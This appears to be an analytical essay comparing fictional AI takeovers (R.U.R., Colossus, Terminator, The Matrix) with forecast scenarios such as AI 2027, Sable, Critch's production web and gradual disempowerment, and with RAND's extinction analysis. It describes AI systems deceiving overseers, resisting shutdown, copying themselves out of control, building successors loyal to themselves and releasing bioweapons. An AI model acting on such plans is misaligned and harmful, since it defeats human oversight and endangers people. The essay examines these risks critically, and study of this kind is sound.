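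Skynet gets control of the same weapons as Colossus but destroys cities instead of holding them hostage. It can't then control the survivors by threatening their cities, so it has to hunt them. Its factories build patrol machines and the Terminators, robots that can pass for people. Some survivors hide underground, where children hunt rats for food. The machines send others to camps and keep a few alive to load the bodies of the rest for disposal.

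Of the four stories, Skynet's is the least convincing about how a machine would keep itself running, though it is the one most other films about dangerous AI resemble. The Terminator films never explain how Skynet gets through the first months after the war. The nuclear exchange it causes would wreck many power stations, mines and factories, and kill the people who know how to run them. Robots could do that work later, but somebody has to build the first ones. Čapek's Robots, though much less intelligent, spare the factories, and Colossus has its own reactor and billions of potential workers.

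The Terminator story is also the most hopeful. By 2029 a resistance led by Sarah's son John has broken Skynet's defences, and Skynet sends a Terminator back to 1984 to kill Sarah before John is born. In the second film, Sarah and John destroy Cyberdyne's research, hoping that nobody will ever build Skynet. A viewer could come away more worried about military AI but also more confident that a few determined people could stop it.

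### A war over sunlight

In *The Matrix*, people try to win a war by cutting off the machines' energy. *The Second Renaissance*, which the Wachowskis wrote and Mahiro Maeda directed, shows how the war began. Robots do nearly all the world's work. A household robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, who was going to have it scrapped, and says at its trial that it didn't want to die. Governments begin destroying robots. The surviving machines set up their own country, Zero One, and sell such good products that other countries' economies shrink. Human governments blockade Zero One, refuse it a seat at the United Nations, and finally bomb it.

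The machines in this version first gain industrial power peacefully, through trade. They conquer territory only after people attack them, with the advantage of being less vulnerable to heat and radiation. In the original film, Morpheus, who leads a group of rebels, says nobody knows which side struck first, only that people scorched the sky. In the American Society of Cinematographers' *flashback the matrix*, the film's cinematographer, Bill Pope, says instead that AI had already taken over the world. He says people blacked out the sun to regain control because the computers ran on solar power.

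Blocking out the sun is a terrible plan in either version. It kills people's crops as well as cutting off the machines' electricity, and the machines can look for another source of energy. Booker Horror's *The Matrix (1999, dir. The Wachowskis)* describes the machines' response as retaliation. They keep people in pods and use their bodies for power.

In the film *The Matrix*, machines control everything people need to live. They grow babies in fields of pods and liquefy the dead to feed the living. Nearly everyone's mind is in the Matrix, a simulation of a city at the end of the twentieth century. The machines' rule is unusually stable because most prisoners don't know they are prisoners. An earlier version of the simulation was designed to make everyone happy, but people wouldn't accept it, and many of them died. The only real human city, Zion, lies deep underground, where the earth is still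 warm.

In the version of his speech given in Library of Social Science's *The Matrix (1999)*, Morpheus explains the machines' power supply by saying that a human body generates more bio-electricity than a 120-volt battery and over 25,000 BTUs of heat. These figures don't show how much power a body supplies. Voltage doesn't measure how much energy a battery holds. The BTU does measure energy, but Morpheus doesn't say how long the body takes to produce that much. An adult at rest gives off roughly 100 watts, so producing 25,000 BTUs, or about 26 million joules, would take about three days.

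All of that energy comes from food. Over any period,

energy in food = heat + work + energy stored in the body,

if the small losses in waste are left out. The machines can't get more heat and work out of a person over a lifetime than they put in as food. They would also lose most of the heat when they turned it into electricity. The largest share that any engine can convert is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), with temperatures in kelvin. For a body at 310 K (37°C) in surroundings at 283 K (10°C), that comes to about 9 per cent, so each person would supply less than 9 watts. Burning the food would give far more.

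Feeding the dead to the living wouldn't sustain a population. An adult body contains perhaps 10 kilograms of fat and 12 of protein, enough to feed another adult for about two months, but the person who died had been eating for years. Without a new supply of food, each generation would be much smaller than the one before.

Morpheus adds that the machines combine body heat with "a form of fusion", which leaves unclear why they don't use fusion alone, or the heat that keeps Zion warm. A reader commenting on Mike Brotherton's blog (2009) suggested that cows, or shapeless blobs of living tissue, would produce as much energy without rebelling or needing a virtual world. The same comment and a screenwriter's post on John August's blog propose a better reason for keeping people, which is to use their brains as processors. That would remove the energy objection, because a computer can be worth running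 even though it uses more energy than it gives back. The film would still have to explain what a human brain can do that such advanced machines can't.

The mistake of treating human bodies as a useful power source affects only the end of the plot. Machines could still win a war over energy, and people could still ruin their own farms trying to stop them.

### Why the machines turn on people

The characters in *R.U.R.* disagree about what caused the Robots' revolt against servitude. Dr Gall, the company's physiologist, blames himself because he secretly made a few hundred Robots more irritable and more human. Helena had asked him to, hoping that more human Robots would not hate people. Busman replies that there is only one altered Robot for every million ordinary ones, so the change can't matter. He blames the number of Robots, which customer demand determined, and Alquist blames the pursuit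 of profit. Busman's argument is weaker than he thinks, because a few hundred leaders may be enough to start a revolution among obedient workers.

Čapek's Robots resent their masters and also copy them. Radius wants to be "master over people" and doesn't ask for wages or rest. When Alquist later asks why the Robots killed everyone, Radius says that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human, and tells him to read history.

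Self-defence is a simpler motive and doesn't require hatred. B1-66ER kills to avoid being scrapped, and in *Terminator 2* Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off. Staying switched on is a familiar instrumental goal, so a machine might defend itself whatever else it wanted. In Reese's account in the first film, however, Skynet decides that people are a threat before anyone has tried to stop it.

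Colossus enforces peace and arguably never abandons its original purpose. Strange Horizons explains why that purpose leads to absolute power. People start wars, so a machine that has to prevent war must control people. The third step of the plot, when the machine's aims diverge from its makers', is hard to locate in this story because the aims may never have matched. The designers wanted peace along with freedom, privacy and their own lives, but they built a machine that pursued only peace. Colossus is misaligned in much the same way as Williamson's humanoids, although it is far more willing to kill.

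Each motive suggests a different remedy. If machines rebel because people mistreat them, people should treat them better, as *The Second Renaissance* implies, though Helena's attempt to do so in *R.U.R.* may have helped to cause the revolt. If machines defend themselves against being switched off, engineers need to build machines that accept being switched off. The makers of Colossus, which nobody had mistreated, needed to give it a better description of what they wanted and to keep some way of overruling it in case they got the description wrong. In all four stories the machines care what people do, if only because people are in their way, and none of them destroys humanity as a side effect of some other project.

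### What the drama requires

A network of computers is dull to look at, so writers give it a personality or represent it with a character. Colossus has a voice, and SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* calls it emotionless and arrogant, unlike the neurotic computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Skynet hardly appears in the first two *Terminator* films, which focus on Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator and its successors. *The Matrix* has Agent Smith, a program that loathes the simulation it polices. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes Čapek's complaint, after a public discussion of the play in London, that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

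The audience also needs to see a fight that lasts. In *R.U.R.*, thousands of Robots surround the house and then stand silently outside for much of the third act, while the managers argue about who is to blame. Domin says the managers couldn't hold out for five minutes and wonders why the Robots don't attack. The only good explanation is that an attack would end the play. In *The Terminator*, time travel prolongs the fight by replacing a war between armies with one killer chasing one woman through ordinary streets, which gives her a chance.

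Somebody has to survive in these stories, and the writer has to explain why. Colossus has the best reason to keep people alive, because it was built to protect them and needs their labor. Čapek's Robots spare Alquist because he works with his hands, and later find that they should have spared a scientist. Skynet tries to kill everyone and fails. The human batteries of *The Matrix* are the least believable explanation, but John August's post notes that the film needs them, since a machine acting logically would otherwise have no reason to keep anyone alive.

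These habits both exaggerate and understate the danger. Films make machines more hateful and violent than they would need to be, which supports people who think such stories exaggerate the threat. But films also make machines slower, easier to recognise and easier to beat. A machine much cleverer than people would have little reason to announce itself, or to fight before it was sure of winning. Of the four stories, the film of *Colossus* is the least comforting on this point, because the machine sees through every plan against it and is still in charge at the end.

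Scalar's essay nonetheless calls the film "disarmingly ineffectual" as a warning. It considers the premise, that both superpowers would irrevocably give computers control of their missiles, too implausible to frighten anyone. This is one critic's judgement, unsupported by evidence from audiences. Few people saw the film when it came out. It cost $2 million to make and took about $309,000 at the American cinemas that *Variety* tracked.

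## Takeover scenarios written as forecasts and warnings

In 1965, a year before Jones published *Colossus*, the British mathematician I. J. Good explained in his essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* how a machine might come to surpass people. He imagined a machine that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point.

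Good's essay, which is not mainly a warning, begins by claiming that human survival depends on building a superintelligent machine early. Good thought somebody would probably build one before 2000.

His argument also leaves open how fast the explosion would be. If the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before, all the generations together take less than four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), though a physical limit might stop the process sooner. But if improvements become so hard to find that each generation takes longer than the last, there would be no explosion.

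Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied the rest of the plot in *Superintelligence* (2014). His takeover scenario has four phases:

1. Programmers build an AI that can improve itself a little but still depends on them.
2. The AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, and an intelligence explosion follows. It then acquires whatever other skills it lacks, such as strategy and persuasion.
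3. It makes a long-term plan and prepares in secret, because people could still stop it.
4. When it no longer needs secrecy, it carries out the plan openly.

Colossus starts issuing threats while people can still plot against it, whereas Bostrom's AI would reveal nothing until secrecy no longer mattered. The last phase might begin with a sudden attack that kills everyone, but Bostrom also considers an AI so secure that it doesn't bother to attack. It starts building on the land it wants, including farms and cities, without issuing an ultimatum. Within days or weeks, solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing centres and rocket launchers cover the Earth's surface, and people die because they have lost their habitat.

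### Harm without hatred

Bostrom's AI differs from the machines in fiction mainly in its motive. It harms people because they live on land, and use energy, that it could use for something else, and it needs no opinion of them to do so. In fiction, Čapek's Robots resent their masters, Skynet treats people as a threat, and Colossus wants to govern them.

The reasoning starts from instrumental goals, which help an agent achieve almost any final goal (something it wants for its own sake). The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom lists five instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. A machine that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips would both do better with more electricity,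 and both would need to stay switched on.

Nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, but if this argument is right, scenario writers can still predict that it would seek control of power stations. Bostrom adds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine wouldn't start caring about people just because it became more intelligent.

An obvious objection is that many goals are small. A machine told to make exactly a million paperclips could surely make them and stop. Bostrom answers that it could never be quite certain it had made a million, so it might go on using resources to count and check. Let p(r) be its chance of success with resources r. A machine that cares only about this chance will take more whenever

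p(r + extra) > p(r),

however small the gain. It would stop if taking more cost it something it cared about, or if it was content with a good enough chance. Bostrom's answer therefore works against a machine that maximises relentlessly, and a critic can reasonably doubt that engineers will build one.

If the argument holds, some remedies from fiction won't help. Such a machine would still have reason to take people's land even if they treated it kindly and promised never to switch it off.

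### The race ending of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the best-known recent scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until its AI has replaced humanity, and they date nearly every step. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and its readers have included politicians. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They first wrote the "race" ending, which they found most plausible, and then a "slowdown" ending in which people stay in control, but they recommend neither. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

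*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to speed up AI research, with each system helping to build the next. By the end of 2026 in the scenario, AI uses 38 gigawatts worldwide and 2.5 per cent of America's generating capacity. During 2027 the systems overtake people at every task.

The fourth system, Agent-4, is misaligned. Its training rewards success, but rewards honesty only where somebody can check it. Agent-4 comes to want to keep doing research and to gain knowledge and influence, and it cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain the origin of instrumental goals slightly differently from Bostrom. In their account, an AI first gathers information and resources in order to be helpful, and training then makes it want to do so for its own sake. Individual copies of Agent-4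 don't mind being switched off, but the collective tries to preserve itself, much as companies do.

OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people.

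For the next two years, AI gains control mostly because people come to depend on it. Officials rely on Agent-5 because it gives better advice than anyone else can. People are very optimistic in December 2027, which is probably the last month in which they could have kept control. In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own side that the other side is building terrible weapons. Both countries set up special zones where AI plans the economy and tells human workers how to build its factories. By the end of the year these zones produce a million robots a month and use most of their new capacity to expand further.

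In 2029 the two AIs make a deal, as Colossus and Guardian did. They propose a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will serve everyone. People have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, and they trust the machines more with each week that passes without a betrayal.

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into places where people live, and for about three months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it finds people too much in the way and kills nearly all of them by releasing biological weapons in major cities. By 2035 laboratories, data centres and particle colliders cover the Earth.

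Food hardly appears in this story. Nobody starves, because the machines keep people comfortable until they kill them, and farmland matters only as land to build on. Cities become important at the end because most people live there.

The speed comes from repeated doubling. The human economy doubles about every twenty years, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think a fully robotic one might double in a year or less. If factories covered a thousandth of the world's land and their area doubled with output, they would cover all of it after ten doublings, which would take 200 years at the human rate and ten years at one doubling a year. Half the land would still be free with one doubling left, so people who waited for land to run short would have very little time to act.

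The dates in *AI 2027* are harder to accept. The scenario has economic growth speed up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, which implies that the economy doubles about every eight months. At that rate, it would become only about six times larger between mid-2028 and early 2030. For factories to fill large parts of the ocean by then, the robot part of the economy would have to grow much faster than the whole, or use space very wastefully.

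### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a faster and bleaker story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the subject of the Harvard talk in March 2026. A fictional company, Galvanic, has built Sable, an AI that has a long-term memory and does its reasoning in a form people can't read. One night Galvanic sets it to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics, using an enormous number of chips. More resources and fewer restrictions would improve Sable's chances of getting what it wants, so it begins to seek those too.

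It hides this from Galvanic and gets copies of itself out of the company's control. It then acquires money and human helpers, and it hinders other AI projects because another superintelligence could be a more dangerous rival than any government.

Unlike Bostrom's AI, Sable isn't yet a superintelligence when its story begins, and it needs people to run the power stations and make its chips. It makes people more dependent on AI by releasing an engineered disease that gives them cancer. The survivors need AI to find treatments and robots to do the jobs of the sick and the dead, so they give machines more computing power and more of the economy. In *AI 2027*, people already depend on the machines before the killing starts.

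Once machines can run the supply chains, Sable makes itself far more intelligent and no longer needs people. Its machines spread across the planet and generate so much power that the waste heat boils the oceans. Sable destroys agriculture only as a side effect of turning farms, cities and everything else into raw material, and it sends probes to other stars to find more.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this path. They argue that the ending is easier to predict than the route, just as someone playing a much stronger chess program can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them. Critics therefore can't refute the book by finding one unlikely step in the story. For the same reason, the story adds little support to the argument that a superintelligence would win, and readers have to judge that argument separately.

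The chess comparison also favors the machine, because chess players start with the same pieces, while people start with all the power stations, mines and chip factories. A machine that plans better than any person may still need years to build its own versions of these, and people might notice. Sable's disease is meant to get around this difficulty.

### Takeover without a plot

The other recent line of scenarios has no scheming machine. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described what he called a production web. In this scenario, software firms sell an assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it make decisions faster, and the rest fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading mainly with one another. Together with robotic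 manufacturers, they can soon make almost anything without outside help if they have electricity, materials and somewhere to build. They replace their workers, who get very generous retirement packages.

For a while people do well, because the companies sell them excellent goods at very low prices. This also makes the companies hard to stop in court, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers. Their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people need the companies' facilities to survive and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then gradually run out, because the machines don't need them.

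Critch tells three versions of this story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in the third the banks automate themselves to keep up. People die out in all three. He compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the stray soon rejoins them. Similarly, shutting down one company or repairing one AI system would make little difference, because competition would push the others in the same direction.

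If each company's software does what its owners want, it is strange that none of the companies in the story protects the farmland, since human shareholders need to eat. A defender can answer that each board would like to slow down and supervise its software more closely but would lose business by doing so alone, so it lets the software consult it less and less. On this account, the disaster happens because the companies fail to reach an agreement that everybody would have preferred. Such failures are common but not inevitable. Governments did agree, for example, to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

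In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from companies to culture and government. They think large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and shop, but mainly because economies, armies and governments can't work without people. About 60 per cent of America's national income pays for labour, a share that has changed little in a century. Workers spend their wages, which gives companies a reason to make what workers want.

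Institutions serve people partly because they need their work, and this reason weakens if AI does the work instead. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less need to keep its citizens productive or content, and Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that rely on oil revenue. Governments could also replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, with automated forces that may not refuse. Culture could drift away from human interests as well, once AI systems write most of what people read and keep many of them company.

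Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with using one institution to repair another. They argue that if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would come to depend on the state just as it was ceasing to need them.

They describe two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop maintaining the supply chains they rely on. Suppose someone has an income of 100 and spends 30 of it on food and power. If the income doubles to 200 while those prices rise sevenfold, the same food and power cost 210. The person can no longer afford enough of them, even though the economy is booming and entertainment might still be nearly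 free.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the power stations keep running but supply other customers, and nobody cuts off a city's electricity. They say little about cities specifically, though city dwellers would be badly exposed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps this pathway as a flowchart that also ends with people who can't afford to survive. It suggests focusing on how society adopts AI and on meeting people's needs, since there is no single dangerous machine to contain.

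Gradual disempowerment may not require misaligned machines in the usual sense, because each system could follow its instructions while people as a whole lose control.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the two families of scenario decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, overwhelming event, usually caused by a superintelligence. Accumulative risks come from many smaller harms that wear down institutions until something triggers an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main example, a "perfect storm" of manipulation by AI assistants, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

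Harms that a society can survive one at a time may still be dangerous together. As a rough model, if a healthy society can absorb a shock of size R, and earlier harms have used up an amount h of that capacity, then any shock larger than R − h will bring it down, so the last shock may look ordinary. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal had a similar pattern on a far smaller scale.

Kasirzadeh's scenario differs from gradual disempowerment, although writers often group them together. Hers ends with society breaking down, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account the economy and the state may work better than ever but no longer serve people. A country could avoid Kasirzadeh's collapse by repairing its institutions after each crisis and still hand more and more decisions to machines.

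How quickly people lose control in these scenarios doesn't determine whether the machines use violence. *AI 2027* is a slow scenario, but its two years of willing dependence end in a massacre.

The distinction also affects the argument about distraction. Bias, surveillance and lost jobs are separate from extinction in a decisive scenario, and may compete with it for attention. In an accumulative scenario, they help cause the catastrophe, so someone who works on them is also working on existential risk.

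### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published a criticism of the gradual scenarios in August 2026. His main complaint is that the people in them are too passive. In his reading, the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition.

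Jedlička has good historical reasons to expect resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters struck over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, and Jedlička thinks they may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He imagines politics dividing between people whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced, possibly to the point of violent conflict.

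He also doubts that the whole world would go the same way. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social security, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls its economy, and the United States regulates AI much less. These differences could lead to different outcomes in different places, whereas Kulveit and colleagues call the disempowerment they fear "global and permanent". On this point he finds *AI 2027*, with its rivalry between America and China, closer to how events might go.

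He proposes that the most serious disruption might come before any superintelligence exists. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. If he is right, takeover scenarios could affect whether they come true, by frightening people into resistance or by persuading governments to race to build advanced AI.

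One answer from defenders of the gradual scenarios is that Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also argue that automated surveillance and policing could make protest and revolution ineffective. Jedlička acknowledges this last argument but thinks they treat the subject only in passing.

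A better answer is that strikes worked because employers needed the strikers. Gradual disempowerment is a claim about what happens when employers, armies and tax collectors no longer need people, so past strikes are weak evidence about it. The machine-breakers also give Jedlička little support, since he concedes that their direct effects were often short-lived.

National differences in regulation may not last. In the third version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In Butler's Erewhon, the enemies of machinery likewise needed better machines to win their civil war. Conflict could also speed up automation, since a government that fears its rivals or its own citizens has more reason to build automated forces.

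The gradual scenarios describe what happens if nobody intervenes successfully. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening human control, so a political movement that achieved those things would be following their advice.

These answers work best for the late stages. Early on, companies still need workers and states still need taxpayers, so the strikes and elections Jedlička describes could change the outcome. He has shown that a smooth slide is unlikely, but not that the people who object would win. If they lost a violent struggle, humanity would be no better off.

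### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The AI Futures Project has already graded the predictions its scenario *AI 2027* made for 2025, whereas most takeover stories can't be checked until it is too late to matter. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It judges most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, including the one that AI agents would look impressive but struggle to find widespread use.

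| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concern computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Weighting all fifteen equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. AI Futures Project considers computing power a less important sign of progress than what the systems can do, so it prefers to average by category, which gives between 58 and 66 per cent.

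One result also depends on whether progress is compared with the group's 2025 model or with the curve they originally published, which contained an error. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a programming task can be before AI stops completing it reliably. On this measure, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the 2025 model but only 0.66 times the pace of the original curve.

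If progress is slower, the scenario's events happen later but in the same order. The scenario was published about 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65 per cent of its pace, the progress it predicts for those months would take about 32 months, so the events it sets in 2027 would begin in late 2027 and run until mid-2029. AI Futures Project puts them between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly from now on.

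The group's forecasts have since moved earlier again. The group tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened slightly more by August.

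The writers graded their own work, though they published the individual predictions and results in a spreadsheet that anyone can check. A more serious limit is that the 2025 predictions cover the part of the story before anything goes wrong. They concern how fast AI improves and how much money it makes, so a good grade on them gives little support to the committee's vote, the robot zones or the killings of 2030. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* argued that revenue and test scores are easy to grade, but that nobody can grade whether an AI system shares its makers' aims until something goes seriously wrong.

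## How far the story's steps match what is known

Readers can test a scenario by waiting for its dates to pass. They can also compare each of the five steps of the takeover plot with experiments, accidents and what engineers know about power and food. The stories add little to that evidence.

### Why a story is weak evidence

In 2002, Nick Bostrom described what he called good-story bias. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films, television and novels, they will overestimate the chance of whatever makes a good story. Few people would pay to see a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and nothing to replace it, but he thought this might be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots in a war. Bostrom suggested raising one's estimates for dull catastrophes and lowering them for exciting ones, which he thought might raise the total.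 On this reasoning, people overestimate the chance of events like those in *The Terminator* and may underestimate the chance of gradual disempowerment.

Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) makes a broader objection. Even a writer who corrected for every known bias would still have to pick one future and fill it with detail. Yudkowsky shows how odd a story without that choice would look by writing a scene whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent. He thinks viewers treat the *Terminator* films as a historical case, as if the war had happened on another planet. They don't literally believe the films, he reasons, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet becomes self-aware. He once caught himself treating fiction as history when he defended a character in a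 Vernor Vinge novel as "crippled" before remembering that the man didn't exist.

He also makes the point in terms of information, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds on a claim. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim as detailed as the plot of *The Matrix* starts as one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 followed by 30 zeros. After 98 bits of evidence, its odds are still only about one to four, which is roughly where it becomes worth discussing. Seven more bits would bring them to 32 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed to single the claim out from the alternatives, and someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step.

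Yudkowsky argues that stories are not evidence of how likely something is. They can still alert a reader to something they had overlooked. In the film, Colossus's designers make their machine impossible to switch off before they know what it will do, which would be a mistake in a real laboratory too. Yudkowsky himself later helped write the story of Sable.

### Five steps or five routes

Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher odds, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this error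 the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the longer account easier to believe.

A takeover story is a long conjunction. Five steps that each have an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before, have about a 33 per cent chance together. But suppose, again purely for illustration, that a takeover could happen by five independent routes, each with a chance of only 10 per cent. All five fail with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

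1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

The routes look much less alarming than the steps, but they give the higher total.

People who doubt the danger and people who take it seriously tend to make different calculations, both of which are correct but easy to misuse. The doubters list everything a machine would have to do and multiply the probabilities, because it must do all of it. Those who take the danger seriously count the routes a machine could take, because it needs only one.

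A critic who estimates the probability of each step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened will get an overall probability that is too low. The fourth step, for example, is about a machine that already surpasses people and runs the systems they live by. It may be harder to imagine today's machines holding off every attempt to stop them. The answer also depends on how many steps the critic divides the story into. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give 35 per cent, and twenty give 12, so someone who rates every step at 90 per cent out of habit can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into more steps.

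Defenders of the story are wrong to treat its routes as independent. Suppose there are five routes, all needing the same misaligned superintelligence. If there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds one, and each route then has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, each has a 10 per cent chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 34 per cent, compared with about 41 per cent if the routes were independent. If the chance of such a machine is only 10 per cent, the total can't exceed 10 per cent however many routes there are.

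Most takeover scenarios share some conditions. For example, *AI 2027*, Sable and Bostrom's scenario all fail if engineers can reliably give a machine the aims they intended. A sensible way to estimate the chance of a takeover is to multiply the chances of the steps that every route needs, then count the routes that remain. Much of the disagreement is about which steps every route needs.

### What a machine would need to kill everyone

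The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to list such steps in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove this by examining whether a machine could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. They did not examine whether it would try.

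The team judged nuclear weapons the weakest of the three. Even if a machine fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the team thought some people would probably survive and could rebuild. *The Terminator* is realistic in this respect, since some people survive Skynet's nuclear attack and it has to hunt them.

An engineered pandemic was harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, a machine would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team couldn't decide whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they couldn't rule it out.

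The RAND researchers considered extreme global warming a true extinction threat, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them admitting that it is unclear what AI would contribute to it. They also noted that an AI could combine methods, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

From these cases the team drew up four requirements. A machine would need:

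- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help it, or to deceive them, for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that a machine without any one of the four would fail, which is the simplest form of the multiplying argument. But he thinks someone could plausibly build a machine with all four, perhaps by accident, and he supports AI safety research.

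The requirement that a machine aim at extinction fits the three methods RAND studied better than it fits some other routes. In Bostrom's scenario and in Critch's production web, machines use up the land, water or air that people need, so people die even if no machine aims to kill them. RAND's analysis also concerns extinction, which is much harder to achieve than a takeover like that of Colossus, which rules the world while billions of people are alive.

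Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* bases its reply on that difference. It argues that once people have lost control, a machine has no reason to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or have weapons made under a false pretext. This is a good answer to the problem of the last 800,000 survivors, but it doesn't explain how the machine gets control, because it assumes people have already lost it.

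### Breaking into machines that run things

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, covers loss of control rather than extinction. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. The loss is active if systems undermine human oversight, and passive if people rely on them too heavily. The active form roughly matches the later steps of *AI 2027*, and the passive form roughly matches gradual disempowerment.

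Active loss of control requires a system that can undermine control and is inclined to do so, and that somebody has put where it has the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI that a utility has authorised to run a power grid doesn't need to break into it.

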